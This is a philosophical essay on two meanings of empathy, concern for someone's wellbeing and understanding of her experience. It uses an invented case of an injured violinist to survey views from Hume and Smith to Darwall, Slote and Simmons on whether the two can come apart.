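# Concern for a person's wellbeing and understanding of her experience: two meanings of empathy

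## Concern, perspective-taking and the other things called empathy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy* uses the word for knowing what other people think and feel, sharing their thoughts and feelings, and caring about their wellbeing. So a speaker who praises empathy may mean concern that another person's life go well, or an understanding of how things are for her and why they matter to her. In the invented case that follows, the two do not occur together, though most people expect them to.

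In a hypothetical case, a van door has crushed two fingers of Ana's left hand. She plays the violin in a city orchestra, and her surgeon cannot say whether she will regain the speed her career requires. A friend badly wants her to be well. The friend cooks for her, drives her to physiotherapy, lies awake worrying about her, and tells her that she could always teach. But the friend does not understand what playing meant to Ana, and sees the accident as a sore hand and perhaps a lost job. An investigator for the van driver's insurer understands exactly what it meant. Over two long interviews, he has noticed that Ana still talks about her playing in the present tense. He knows that a full claim would require her to argue in front of strangers that she is finished as a violinist, and that she cannot bear to say so. So he offers her a low settlement that would spare her this, with a Friday deadline.

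### The terms, applied to Ana

The friend is concerned for Ana. She wants things to go well for Ana for Ana's own sake, worries while the hand is in doubt, and will be glad if it heals. The two women need not share a feeling, since the friend may be anxious on a day when Ana is merely numb. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the social psychologist Batson calls this attitude empathic concern and describes it as feeling for another person, in contrast to feeling as she feels. The concern is for Ana's wellbeing, meaning how well her life goes, which can differ from what she wants. The friend can be concerned for Ana even in thinking she would be better off out of the orchestra.

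An emotion can be about another person without being concern for her. Malbois (2023), in *What is Sympathy?*, gives the example of Sirius, who fears that his ex-partner will get hurt wingsuit flying, because he needs someone to look after the children that weekend. The possible accident is the object of his fear. The fear makes sense because of his plans, which Malbois calls its focus. The investigator could easily worry in the same way that Ana's hand will get worse, because that would cost the company more. Her hand would then be the object of his worry, and the company's money would be the focus. An emotion belongs to concern for Ana when she herself is the focus.

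Accounts of concern differ on whether its definition should include a motive. The definition above includes one, since wanting Ana to be well is an intrinsic motivation, a readiness to benefit her as an end in itself. Giovannelli, in *In Sympathy with Narrative Characters* (2012), likewise includes in sympathy a desire that the other person's good situation should last. For Batson, empathic concern is an emotion that arises when someone perceives another person's need and already values that person's welfare, and the altruistic motive is a separate state that the emotion produces. That the emotion produces this motive is a hypothesis, which he and others spent decades testing in experiments. If the definition of concern already includes the motive, then it is true by definition that concern moves people to help, and experiments cannot discover it.

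Perspective-taking is the activity of working out or imagining how a situation looks and feels from another person's point of view. Batson distinguishes two ways of doing it, which he calls imagine-self and imagine-other. In imagine-self, Ana's friend asks how she herself would feel with a damaged hand, and because she does not play an instrument, she concludes that she would manage. In imagine-other, she asks how Ana feels, given who Ana is. Adam Smith drew the same distinction in 1759. To enter into a man's grief for his only son, he wrote, I imagine being that man, with his character and profession, rather than ask what I would suffer with my own. Batson thinks imagine-self can be a stepping stone to understanding someone, but a slippery one, because people get caught up in their own reactions.

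The investigator imagines what Ana's situation is like for her, and he does it well. He does not need to care about her wellbeing or share a feeling with her to do this, and the definition includes no motive beyond whatever purpose led him to imagine her experience. Batson mentions skilled negotiators and chess players, who imagine an opponent's position in order to thwart that opponent.

When perspective-taking succeeds, it yields recognition, which is appreciating what an experience is like for someone and why it matters to her. By definition, recognition requires neither a shared feeling nor any motive, such as a desire to help. It can also come without perspective-taking, since an older violinist who lost her own career this way might need no effort of imagination. Someone with recognition is aware of Ana's outlook, but of what is good for her only so far as her own sense of what matters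 includes it. The investigator has a good deal of recognition, though whether he could have it fully is disputed. Some philosophers hold that an ideal grasp of another's experience would rule out indifference to her, and they disagree with their critics about what such a grasp would require.

Mindreading, a broader and less demanding notion, means attributing beliefs, desires, goals and feelings to others by any method. Many authors call it cognitive empathy. A clerk who opens Ana's file, sees the words "violinist" and "left hand", and infers from a handbook that she is probably anxious has read her mind in this sense. He doesn't share her feelings or know them from the inside, and he need not care how she fares or want to do anything about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "cognitive empathy" may be a misleading label, since people tend to associate empathy with knowing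 from the inside how someone feels.

In affective empathy, a feeling does pass from one person to another. Ana's desk partner, who shares a music stand with her, watches her try to bend her fingers and feels dread. She feels it because Ana does, and she knows that the dread is Ana's. The definition requires only that a feeling be shared in this way, and doesn't mention anyone's good or a motive. On the encyclopedia's account, the partner's dread must also be about the same thing as Ana's, so dread at having to get used to a new partner would not qualify.

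Authors differ over how closely the two people's feelings must match. Some require very similar states. The psychologist Martin Hoffman requires only a feeling that fits the other person's situation better than one's own, so he includes the sadness of someone watching a child who plays happily, not knowing that she is seriously ill. Suppose a radiographer has seen a bad scan of Ana's hand and feels dread while Ana, who has not heard the result, jokes in the waiting room. Hoffman would count that dread as empathy, but it would not qualify under the stricter definition.

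In emotional contagion, a person catches someone else's feeling and takes it for their own. In the week after the accident, the mood among the violinists sinks, and a substitute who has never met Ana goes home gloomy without knowing why. He isn't concerned for anyone's wellbeing, and the definition of contagion doesn't include a motive. Much the same probably happens when a newborn cries on hearing another newborn cry.

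One more colleague cannot stand the sight of the bandage and has started using the other corridor. This is personal distress, being upset by another's suffering in a way that makes one want relief for oneself. He may share none of Ana's feelings, since she is grieving and he is rattled. This definition does include a motive, the desire for relief, which he can satisfy by helping Ana or, more easily, by avoiding her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* offers this as one reading of the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which the priest and the Levite crossed the road because the wounded man's suffering overwhelmed them, not because they were indifferent.

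In real life, these states occur together. In the Stanford entry's example, a person at the funeral of a friend's child may catch the sadness in the room, imagine what the parents feel, feel sorry for them, and also be upset at having to attend when she has pressing business elsewhere. One state can also turn into another. A shared feeling that grows too strong may become personal distress and displace concern. A psychologist who reports a finding about "empathy" therefore has to specify which of these states she measured.

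### Where the words came from

Eighteenth-century writers used one word, sympathy, for much of this. In *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume used it for our propensity to receive other people's inclinations and sentiments by communication. For example, I form an idea of your anger, and my imagination turns the idea into a fainter anger of my own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume used the word in at least four senses, including contagion, the power of suggestion and something close to benevolence. Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, used it for fellow-feeling with any passion, and explained our fellow-feeling with misery by our "changing places in fancy with the sufferer". The word "empathy" came later, when Edward Titchener, a psychologist at Cornell, used it in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling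 into". Jardine and Szanto (2017), in *Empathy in the Phenomenological Tradition*, trace *Einfühlung* to nineteenth-century writing about works of art, and credit the psychologist Theodor Lipps with extending the idea from artworks to persons. Lipps, who also translated Hume's *Treatise* into German, thought that when we see an angry face we instinctively imitate it, that the imitation revives an anger we have felt before, and that we then read this anger into the face.

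Twentieth-century psychologists then used the new word in two ways. Some wanted to know how accurately people judge one another, and defined empathy as a kind of understanding. Others shared Hume's and Smith's interest in what binds people together, and defined it as a kind of emotion. In 1969 Ezra Stotland defined empathy as reacting emotionally because one perceives that another person is having or about to have an emotion. This definition was so broad that it included envy and delight in someone's misfortune. In *These Things Called Empathy* (2009), Batson listed eight phenomena that go by the name and insisted that they are separate psychological states, not parts of a single thing.

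Philosophers have defined "sympathy" and "empathy" in different ways. The German phenomenologist Max Scheler used "sympathy" only for pity and for rejoicing with someone, and argued in *The Nature of Sympathy* that pity presupposes some knowledge of what the other person is going through. *I Feel You* defends a reading of Scheler on which this knowledge comes through a special kind of feeling that makes us aware of another's emotion without our having it. Stephen Darwall uses "sympathy" for caring about a person while seeing her situation from outside, and "empathy" for feelings that come from entering her standpoint or from contagion. *‘Care, Simpliciter’* explains one variety of this empathy, projective empathy, in which a person puts himself in the other's position to work out what to feel. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom uses "empathy" mainly for the sharing of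 feelings, and recommends what he calls rational compassion instead.

| Author | The author's word | Nearest equivalent among the terms above |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | sympathy | affective empathy, sometimes emotional contagion |
| Hume | benevolence | concern |
| Smith | sympathy, fellow-feeling | affective empathy reached by perspective-taking, often with approval of the feeling added |
| Scheler | sympathy (pity, rejoicing with) | concern, without a shared feeling |
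| Scheler | empathy | recognition, without a shared feeling |
| Batson | empathic concern | concern for someone in need, with the motive as its effect |
| Batson | imagine-other, imagine-self | two forms of perspective-taking |
| Darwall | sympathy | concern for someone whose wellbeing is under threat |
| Darwall | empathy | affective empathy or emotional contagion; in its projective form, perspective-taking |
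| Bloom | empathy | affective empathy |
| Bloom | compassion | concern |

Many disagreements about empathy arise because people use the word for different things. Bloom opposes relying on shared feelings, while Batson's evidence is about concern, so both could be right even though Bloom's book looks like an attack on Batson's views.

Some disagreements remain even after accounting for differences in terminology. When the primatologist Frans de Waal commented on Batson's 2009 essay, he wrote that nobody would call a reaction empathy if it had no emotional component. Batson replied that the label is not crucial and that the two of them were probably talking about different things. But he also took de Waal's model to imply that we cannot feel for someone unless we first feel as she does, and he doubted this. We can be concerned for an accident victim who is unconscious. The example is good but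 perhaps not decisive, because a defender of de Waal could use Hoffman's looser definition and say that we feel what the victim would feel if she were awake.

### What remains to be decided

The first of three remaining questions is whether either attitude can exist without the other. In the story, the friend has concern but little recognition, while the investigator has recognition and no concern. But I invented the case and could make Ana's investigator as perceptive as I liked, so it is weak evidence about what real minds can do. A skeptic might say that the friend cares about a partly imagined woman, or that the investigator has failed to grasp how bad this is for Ana.

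Concern includes wanting by definition, but how much that wanting must lead a person to do is an open question. A second friend could sincerely wish Ana well and never call her. Whether recognition must motivate at all is a harder question, because its definition includes no motive, yet some philosophers think that fully grasping Ana's dread would supply one.

Which of the two should guide how people treat Ana? Suppose the friend is right that she would be happier teaching. Ana has heard the argument and half believes it, but she still wants a risky second operation for a small chance of playing again. Someone guided by concern for her wellbeing will try to talk her out of it, while someone who goes by what playing means to her may drive her to the hospital.

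## The view that understanding a person and caring about her are separate

Many philosophers would not find Ana's friend or the investigator odd. They think that concern and understanding are different attitudes, and that only concern by its nature motivates people to benefit someone. In their view, people use understanding for whatever purposes they already have. Concern motivates by definition, because it includes wanting someone to be well. But it takes an argument to show that understanding brings no such motive with it, and that each attitude can exist without the other.

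### Scheler on fellow-feeling and cruelty

Max Scheler worked out an early version of the view in 1913, separating *Nachfühlen* (vicarious feeling) from *Mitgefühl* (fellow-feeling). According to *In the mood of the other*, an article on diagnosis in psychiatry, a person who feels vicariously perceives someone's emotion but keeps a distance from it and does not respond to it. Fellow-feeling is a response to the other person's emotion. If a woman enjoys a slice of cake, a friend may be glad that she is enjoying it even if he doesn't like cake, and his gladness differs from her pleasure in quality and content. Malbois reads Scheler as holding that we can feel for someone without feeling her emotion or taking her perspective.

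Fellow-feeling in Scheler's sense is not quite concern, though. In *The Nature of Sympathy* he points out that one can share a man's joy at someone else's misfortune. The German text, *Wesen und Formen der Sympathie*, describes fellow-feeling as blind to the value of what the other person feels. Someone who loves a cruel man, by contrast, will often suffer because he enjoys others' misfortune. If Ana took pleasure in a rival's broken wrist, a colleague with mere fellow-feeling would share her pleasure, while one who wanted her life to go well might worry about what was happening to Ana.

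Scheler also argued that cruelty requires awareness of another person's pain, so it is not a kind of insensitivity. The cruel man enjoys his victim's pain, and enjoys it more as he senses it growing. The merely brutal man disregards other people's pain. A soldier who shoves an old man out of a doorway to get past is brutal. If he stops to find out which knee hurts so that he can enjoy the man's pain, he is becoming cruel. Teaching him more about what the pain is like would probably not make him gentler.

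Breithaupt (2019), in *The Dark Sides of Empathy*, likewise treats the ability to empathize as a prerequisite for deliberate cruelty and humiliation. Humiliation is the better example, because a tormentor who wants to humiliate a woman must know what she is proud of and what she would hate others to see. Such knowledge is a good part of what recognition means. *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for Its Own Sake* defines cruelty as a disposition to delight in inflicting suffering, and adds that cruel people need not properly understand their victims' moral standing. A critic could therefore say that the tormentor knows what the suffering is like but fails to grasp that it matters. One of the main points in dispute is whether this is a gap in his understanding of *her* or only in his morals.

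### Darwall's distinctions

In *Empathy, Sympathy, Care*, Darwall (1998) distinguishes sympathy from empathy using an example from Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. Someone suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well. Mengzi writes that anyone would feel alarm and compassion, and not in order to get on good terms with the child's parents (quoted in Schwitzgebel, 2025). Sympathy, in Darwall's sense, is concern for someone for his own sake, in response to an apparent threat to his good. Empathy with the child is feeling what one imagines he feels, or perhaps what he should feel, such as fear, whether or not one becomes concerned for him.

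Suppose a child is chasing a ball toward a well he hasn't noticed, and an onlooker is alarmed. If she shared his feelings, she would be enjoying herself. Her alarm must come from somewhere else, since it depends on a danger he doesn't know about.

Darwall then goes through several forms of empathy to show how each falls short of sympathy. The most primitive is contagion. The substitute violinist who went home gloomy after Ana's accident had caught a mood, but that mood could not have made him concerned for Ana, because he didn't know it had anything to do with her.

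*'Care, Simpliciter'* notes that in projective empathy people can also judge, though only to a limited extent, whether the feelings they simulate are appropriate. When Ana's desk partner puts herself in Ana's position, she thinks about what Ana thinks about: the left hand, the slow movement, next season's programme. From that standpoint, she sees the loss as a loss of music and hardly thinks about Ana herself.

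Darwall calls the next form proto-sympathetic empathy. The desk partner still feels something of the loss as Ana does, but now she turns her attention back to Ana and considers what it must be like to have these feelings and how they affect Ana's daily life. This makes it easy to become concerned for Ana, hence the name, but the partner could do all this without coming to care about her. A novelist collecting material or the investigator might attend to Ana in the same way.

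With sympathy, the desk partner comes to see Ana as someone who cares about her would, and from that standpoint Ana's wellbeing seems important. The desk partner need not have gone through the earlier forms to feel sympathy, and the onlooker at the well has no time to. Darwall writes that empathy is compatible with "the indifference of pure observation or even the cruelty of sadism". Whether it comes with concern depends on why someone is interested in the other person's perspective.

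### The person who thinks herself worthless

Sadists are a slightly awkward example because readers may suspect that they have misunderstood something. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, gives another example that involves no malice. A deeply depressed woman may care little for herself because she feels she isn't worth caring about. We empathize with her by imagining how worthless she feels, but when we view her with sympathy, she and her welfare seem important. She may be unable to feel this sympathy for herself.

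If a person has little concern for herself, the more fully someone else shares her outlook, the less they will care about her. Darwall imagines a depressed man who grants that an evening with friends would be better for him than staying in bed, but asks why that matters. A self-loathing man might even treat the benefit as a reason to stay at home. A visitor who fully adopted either man's outlook would leave him there, while one who cared about him would see the same facts and call again to invite him out.

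The case shows that adopting someone's outlook is different from caring about her. It is less clear whether the case shows that recognition is also different from caring. Someone can appreciate how worthless a woman feels without seeing her as worthless, even in imagination. A depressed woman who thinks that her good does not matter may still find each morning unbearable. A person who appreciated that would have understood a reason to help her, though he might not be moved by it.

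Darwall also thinks that concern is more than a desire for someone's good. John Stuart Mill observed that people who first want money for what it buys can come to want it for itself. A desire for another person's welfare could arise in the same way. Suppose Ana's agent wanted her to flourish for twenty years because he took a commission, and now that he has retired, he still wants it purely out of habit. If her hand does not heal, he will be frustrated, as he would be by a scratch on his car, whereas someone who cares about her will be sad on her behalf. Darwall adds that we often explain a person's desire for another's good by saying that he cares about her, but never explain his caring by that desire. He builds a theory of welfare on this notion of care.

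Malbois holds that the focus of such an emotion, meaning the person or thing it is felt for, also explains what people do. For example, a woman looking after her nephew is afraid that he will hit the console as he races round the living room on a tricycle. She will grab the boy if she sees the collision as a threat to him, or the ceramic statue on top of the console if she is worried about that. The boy is probably delighted, but knowing how he feels would not tell her which to grab.

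### Understanding from the outside

If caring about a person required imagining her perspective, people could not care about anyone whose perspective they were unable to imagine. Peter Goldie, a British philosopher of the emotions, thought that we often do better not to try to imagine other people's perspectives. In *Dramatic Irony, Narrative, and the External Perspective*, he uses "perspective-shifting" both for imagining what I would do in another person's situation and for imagining being that person, with their traits and other mental dispositions.

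Differences in disposition can make it hard to imagine another person's experience from the inside. Coeckelbergh (2007), in *Who needs empathy?*, illustrates this with Goldie's example of Salieri's envy of Mozart. Most people have envied somebody, but Salieri's disposition is envy of Mozart in particular, and to imagine it from the inside they would have to make their mental lives as much like his as they could. Sofroni (2025) gives the example of a woman who is too brave to fear a mouse. She cannot perceive it as dangerous, so she plausibly cannot imagine responding to it with fear either. If so, she cannot empathize in this way with her friend George, who is afraid of mice.

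Goldie recommends taking an external perspective, which means thinking of the other person as another person. George's friend can think that he believes the mouse will run at him, and that he is frightened, without having to imagine having the belief or the fear herself. She can also keep in mind what she knows and George doesn't. Goldie calls this split between perspectives dramatic irony, as when an audience knows more than a character in a play. He says an adviser who puts herself in the other person's shoes loses sight of what only she knows, and may drift into talking about her own troubles. He compares giving good advice to buying a present, where one should ask what the other person wants.

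Coeckelbergh objects that Goldie makes perspective-taking sound harder than it is, because we don't need to take on Salieri's character. Following Martha Nussbaum, he thinks we can imagine being in a sufferer's place while remaining aware that we are not in it, so good perspective-taking already includes an outside view. He also suspects, but isn't sure, that even a utilitarian adding up suffering must at some point imagine it. In a later essay, Goldie argued that empathizing gives only a distorted picture of another's attitudes. Vanderhoek (2016) replies in *The Indispensability of Empathy* that re-enacting someone's view of a situation can make us notice features we had overlooked.

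Goldie's critics seem to have a point about how people come to understand one another. But their objection does little to weaken the claim that concern and understanding are separate, because both sides are arguing about the best way to understand someone. Coeckelbergh himself agrees that empathy is morally neutral. The external perspective is neutral too, since an insurance investigator could easily adopt it without caring about the person. Goldie makes the narrower point that George's friend can know he is afraid, care about him and carry the mouse outside without shifting perspective.

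### The argument from independence

Sadists and detached observers seem to understand people without caring about them, and the onlooker at the well cares about someone without understanding what her experience is like for her. So neither attitude includes or guarantees the other. In *Imagining Others*, Maibom (2010) defends a similar claim about morality, that people can have moral motivation without being able to imagine being in another's position. She thinks this ability matters most for supererogatory acts, the good deeds that go beyond duty.

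The philosopher Joel Smith (2015), in *What is empathy for?*, gives the first half a precise form. On his definition, A empathizes with B if and only if

1. A is consciously aware that B is in a certain emotional state,
2. A is consciously aware of what being in that state feels like, and
3. on the basis of both, A is consciously aware of how B feels.

Someone can meet the first condition by any means, including being told. The second requires having felt the same state, or one that feels similar enough, but a conscious memory of it is sufficient. An older violinist who lost her own career could therefore empathize with Ana while feeling content herself. None of the three conditions requires care, and Smith accepts that a torturer can meet them all.

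The philosophers Frédérique de Vignemont and Pierre Jacob disagree, holding that to empathize with someone one must care about her affective life. They cite an experiment by Tania Singer and colleagues in which men showed less activity in brain areas associated with empathic responses to pain when the person in pain had earlier behaved unfairly. Smith answers that other things also change this activity, such as believing that the pain is part of a useful therapy, so there is no special reason to think that care is the cause. The experimenters found no significant difference in women, and the sample was small. Smith also thinks that the experimenters measured mirroring, which is only one way of coming to know how someone feels.

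Smith's reply shows that the experiment is not evidence that empathy requires care. It doesn't prove that the torturer's awareness is as complete as a good friend's, because Smith's conditions allow for degrees of knowing how someone feels. A philosopher who thinks that understanding brings concern only when it is complete can therefore accept Smith's definition and deny that the torturer is an exception.

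The next step in the argument is from the independence of the two attitudes to the claim that only concern motivates by nature. The investigator used his understanding of Ana's situation to underpay her. Someone who understood it equally well but cared about her would have used that understanding to find her a lawyer who could spare her the hearing. Since the two understand the same thing and act differently, it is natural to conclude that their motives come from something other than their understanding.

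The investigator's case does not quite establish that conclusion. Understanding Ana might incline anyone to help her, but the investigator's wish to close the file might be stronger. An inclination can exist without being acted on, just as a vase packed in foam is still fragile even though it survives a fall. To rule this out, defenders of the separation need an example of someone who understands another person and feels no inclination to help, rather than someone who overrides one. The sadist may be such a person, but he and the investigator are both invented, so clinical studies of people with psychopathic traits are better evidence.

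### Whether concern needs an object it understands

Critics can also dispute the other half of the argument, that a friend can care about someone without understanding her. If the friend has no idea what she is like or what could help or harm her, the friend's concern might have no definite object. Scheler himself thought that pity presupposes some knowledge of what the other person is going through. The onlooker at the well also has knowledge that the argument leaves out. She sees a child, and she knows that wells are deep and what a fall does to a child.

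Concern does require some knowledge, which limits what the example can show, but it requires little. The onlooker needs to grasp that the child is a living creature for whom things can go badly, and that something bad is about to happen. She does not need to know what the moment is like for the child. Shaun Nichols has proposed a psychological mechanism for concern that requires only a minimal capacity for mindreading.

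Darwall distinguishes two objects of the desire that comes with caring, the person's good and the person herself, for whose sake one wants it. Concern can therefore have a definite object even when the one who cares has almost no idea what would be good for the person. A man whose sister is unconscious in a hospital abroad may know nothing about her injuries or what would help, but he still wants whatever would be good for her.

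Ana's friend is harder to defend, because her picture of Ana is mistaken as well as vague. One test is how she reacts when she learns what playing meant to Ana. If she is upset at having suggested teaching, and starts to ask about the second operation, then she cared about Ana all along. If she is annoyed with Ana for being difficult, she may have been attached to an imagined Ana who was easier to deal with. On this test, concern for a person involves some readiness to learn about her. Darwall makes a similar point when he includes dispositions to attend among the things that caring involves. So someone can care about a person while understanding little about her, but it would be strange to care about her and have no interest in understanding her.

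### Separable attitudes that depend on each other

Someone could accept all these cases and still deny that they show much about ordinary people. Some people born deaf learn to speak, and some people who can hear cannot speak, but it would be a mistake to infer that hearing has little to do with speech, since most children learn to talk by listening. Concern may depend on understanding in much the same way. Joel Smith, who distinguishes the two in his definition, cites evidence that empathy tends to lead to sympathy, and then to altruistic motivation, under the right background conditions. Concern may also improve understanding, because people pay closer attention to those they care about.

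Defenders of the separation can grant all of this. Their claim is about what the attitudes are, and one attitude can cause another only if the two are distinct. A causal connection would still matter a great deal in practice. Parents who wanted a child to grow up caring about others would be foolish to leave out practice in imagining how other people feel just because sadists can imagine it too. Experiments are needed to find out how strong the causal connection is, and whether understanding produces concern or mostly guides concern that is already there.

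A philosopher might also use the point about ordinary people to make a bolder claim, that empathy includes concern when it develops properly. Dogs are correctly described as four-legged, even though a dog that has lost a leg is still a dog. Similarly, the investigator would have empathy, but a stunted form of it, and the sadist and the detached observer would also be defective cases. Defenders of the separation could respond by asking what the investigator, who reads Ana better than her friend does, is doing badly *as someone who understands her*.

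## The view that full empathy includes concern

Some philosophers would answer that the investigator understands Ana well but lacks full empathy, because full empathy includes concern. People often use the word this way. Simmons (2013), in *In Defense of the Moral Significance of Empathy*, cites the Freeh Report on the child abuse scandal at Penn State University, which accused university authorities of "a striking lack of empathy" for the victims because they had not asked about the children's safety and wellbeing. The complaint was about the authorities' lack of concern, not their ability to guess how the children felt.

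Empathy can be defined to include concern. According to *'Care, Simpliciter'*, some writers, such as Blum, refuse to separate the two because they want empathy always to have moral worth. By such a definition the investigator has no empathy, but he still understands Ana as well as before, so defenders of the separation view only need another word for that understanding. An argument for a connection has to start from a notion of empathy that leaves concern out and show that concern comes with it anyway.

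### Gruen's entangled empathy

Lori Gruen, a philosopher at Wesleyan University, includes concern in her definition of what she calls entangled empathy. In *Entangled Empathy* (2015), she argued that people should work on their relationships with animals, by responding to the animals' needs, interests and perspectives, instead of focusing on animals' rights. The book's description, which the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy reprints, defines entangled empathy as a type of caring perception that attends to another's experience of wellbeing and blends emotion with cognition. In Wesleyan University's *Gruen Discusses Her New Book Entangled Empathy*, she says the process begins with acknowledging that we are already in relationships with all sorts of animals, and that most of these relationships are not very good. We then work out how to improve them, which nearly always means promoting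 wellbeing.

Suppose a man leaves his dog alone in a flat for ten hours a day. He has never hurt it, and people could argue about its rights for a long time. On Gruen's approach, he would start from the fact that the dog's day already depends on him, and try to find out what the day is like for this particular dog, which may sleep through it or stand at the door. A vet could check the dog's wellbeing from its weight and teeth without asking what its day is like, and a zoologist could ask out of curiosity. Gruen wants the owner to ask because he cares how the dog is doing.

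Entangled empathy includes concern by definition. Gruen also claims that empathy motivates people morally, but her definition doesn't establish this, and *Commentary on Entangled Empathy by Lori Gruen* (2020) questions it. She can say that the zoologist's empathy isn't entangled, but she would still have to show that paying attention as he does tends to make people care. Gruen also allows, as *'Care, Simpliciter'* points out, that a triage doctor may need to shut off part of her empathy to help as many patients as she can. The doctor presumably does this because she cares about them, so her concern can stay the same while her empathy decreases.

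### Slote's ethics of care

Michael Slote, a philosopher at the University of Miami, gives empathy a much larger role. He belongs to the ethics of care, a movement started by feminist writers in the 1980s that begins from caring relationships rather than rights or rules. Slote, Noddings and colleagues debate his version of it in *A symposium on Michael Slote's The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2010). He thinks that caring grows out of affective empathy, which is what he means by empathy. When a parent gets a child to notice the pain he has caused another child, the child feels bad, and after this happens several times he becomes more empathic and more reluctant to hurt people. Nel Noddings, one of the founders of care ethics, adds that this works only if the child is attached to the adult, and that otherwise he may just sulk.

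Slote then proposes a criterion for all of morality: an act is wrong if and only if it shows that the agent lacks fully developed empathic concern for others. He thinks moral distinctions follow the strength of this concern. We respond more strongly to trouble we can see than to trouble we only know about, so Slote concludes that ignoring a person whose trouble we see is morally worse, other things being equal. He holds that we should rescue trapped miners even if spending the same money on safety equipment would save more lives later, unless the number saved later would be enormous. We are also more averse to causing harm than to allowing it, which is why he thinks it wrong to kill one person to save two.

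The philosopher John Cottingham objects in the symposium that our feelings don't follow the moral distinctions this closely. People may be more upset when a neighbour loses his property in a preventable flood than when a burglar takes it, even though the burglary is the more serious wrong. Slote replies that this is how a spectator feels, and that an agent should be more reluctant to burgle a house than to let a small flood happen. Cottingham also challenges Slote's earlier claim that soldiers who shoot civilians at close range show a greater lack of empathy than those who kill from the air. He thinks modern weapons give us good reason to distrust that reaction, and Slote now says he doesn't know what to think about killing in wartime.

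Slote's ethics could survive these objections without showing that empathy includes concern. His criterion measures empathic *concern*, so the investigator's offer fails it whether or not the investigator felt Ana's dread. Annette Baier, another critic in the symposium, asks why the concern must be empathic, since good nurses relieve distress that would incapacitate them if they felt it. Slote answers that a person can act benevolently without feeling empathic warmth at that moment, but that people become capable of altruism by developing empathy. Those who separate empathy from concern can agree, since they already allow that one may cause the other.

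Five years later, Slote (2015), in *Saucers of Mud*, made the stronger claim that the tie between empathy and concern is conceptual. He argues that when we empathize with someone's distress at her pain, we are distressed by that pain ourselves, and this distress is already a motive to relieve her pain. This is a substantive argument because it derives the wish to help from a shared feeling. The obvious difficulty is that the colleague who can't stand the sight of Ana's bandage is also distressed, but he wants to leave.

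### Denham's account of how concern develops

In *Empathy and Moral Motivation*, Denham explains how a shared feeling can lead to either result. She describes four dimensions of empathy, beginning with resonance, the automatic tendency to reflect other people's expressions and feelings. Babies mimic their caregivers' faces, probably within hours of birth. Like emotional contagion, resonance by itself gives the baby no information about anyone else.

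Attunement requires more. Suppose Sally has a bad toothache. John is attuned to her when he thinks of her pain, resonance gives his own state some of the pain's content and unpleasantness, and he treats this state as information about what hers is like. He then has a motive to respond. Denham thinks he may feel empathic distress, another name for personal distress, and want to get away from Sally, or he may feel empathic concern and want to help her.

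On Denham's account, attunement precedes empathic concern and remains part of it. It helps to determine how unpleasant and intense the concern is, what John attends to, and how strongly he is moved. His concern is about Sally's pain and has some urgency from the start. He doesn't reach it by first noticing a toothache and then consulting a general wish that people be well. Denham therefore doubts Shaun Nichols's proposal that a separate mechanism produces concern.

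Denham says that she is using "empathic concern" stipulatively, for the kind of concern that develops from attunement, and she accepts that there are other kinds. An overworked nurse, for example, may be too tired for attunement and still want her patients to get better. At the end of the essay, though, Denham wonders whether it is fully intelligible to speak of concern without any empathic engagement, because seeing someone as a fellow subject may already involve sharing in her motivations. She doesn't argue for this possibility at length.

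Attunement plausibly gives John's concern much of its strength, but it would do the same for his distress, so it cannot determine whether he calls a dentist or leaves the room. That may depend on how well he copes with unpleasant feelings. It may also depend on how much he already cared about Sally, in which case his concern for her now comes partly from the concern he already had.

### Simmons's argument from self-concern

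Simmons tries to show that anyone who fully shares another person's suffering must have some concern for her. Full empathy, as he defines it, has a cognitive part, which is recognizing what she feels, and an affective part, which is feeling something similar as a result. It doesn't require sharing her whole outlook. Someone can share a Republican's grief for his murdered family without sharing his politics. The argument goes roughly as follows:

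1. A person who suffers dislikes her pain or distress and wants it to end. This concern for herself is part of her suffering.
2. To empathize fully with a state of mind is to recognize it and also to feel it as the other person feels it.
3. So anyone who empathizes fully with her suffering shares her concern about it and feels, as she does, that ending it matters.
4. Anyone who feels that ending her suffering matters has some concern for her wellbeing.
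5. So anyone who has no concern for her wellbeing has failed to share part of her state of mind, and does not fully empathize with her.

Simmons thinks that people who describe indifferent or cruel empathizers have forgotten the affective part of empathy. He can understand how much a hunter wants to shoot a deer, but he has no wish to shoot one or to help the hunter, so he doesn't fully empathize with him. John Deigh had earlier proposed that full empathy means seeing others as whole, autonomous persons whose purposes give their lives a structure. Simmons objects that this rules out full empathy with animals. He adds that a sadist could see his victim as such a person and delight in how much of her life he was ruining.

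The fourth step is doubtful. It seems obvious only if "feels" means the same there as in the third step. Ana's concern for her hand is a wish about herself, that *my* hand should heal. Two runners may have the same wish to win, though neither wants the other to win. So a person can match Ana's wish by having a similar wish about himself or by wanting her hand to heal, and he is concerned for her only in the second case.

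Suppose that a violinist who will get Ana's chair if she leaves imagines being her. For a minute he feels in imagination how badly she wants her hand to recover, and his throat tightens. Then he stops imagining and hopes that her hand stays as it is. Simmons would presumably say that the rival hasn't really shared Ana's desire, as he says of himself and the hunter. But if full empathy requires a real desire for Ana's recovery, the argument shows little more than that people who share Ana's concern for herself are concerned for her. If imagining her desire is enough, the rival is a counterexample.

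Personal distress adds to the problem. The colleague who uses the other corridor wants relief for himself, as Ana does for herself, and in that respect his state is rather like hers. Simmons says that people who become too distressed stop empathizing when they stop being concerned. That may be true, but the only sign he gives that empathy has stopped is the loss of concern.

The best reply is that having a feeling is different from imagining one. Ana's desk partner actually feels dread about Ana's hand. Dreading that the hand won't heal already includes wanting it to heal, so the desk partner needs no further wish. Similarly, someone who dreads rain at her wedding wants the day to be dry. This reply keeps the existing definition of affective empathy, which includes no motive, and doesn't add concern to it. Slote's 2015 argument relies on much the same idea.

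This seems right about many ordinary cases, and it explains why the rival violinist is a weak counterexample if all he did was imagine. But it doesn't establish that the desk partner wants the hand to heal for Ana's sake, as she must if her wish is to count as concern. She might find the dread hard to bear and want Ana to recover so that it will stop. People who are already fond of Ana will probably want her to recover for her own sake without noticing, but then their concern comes partly from their fondness.

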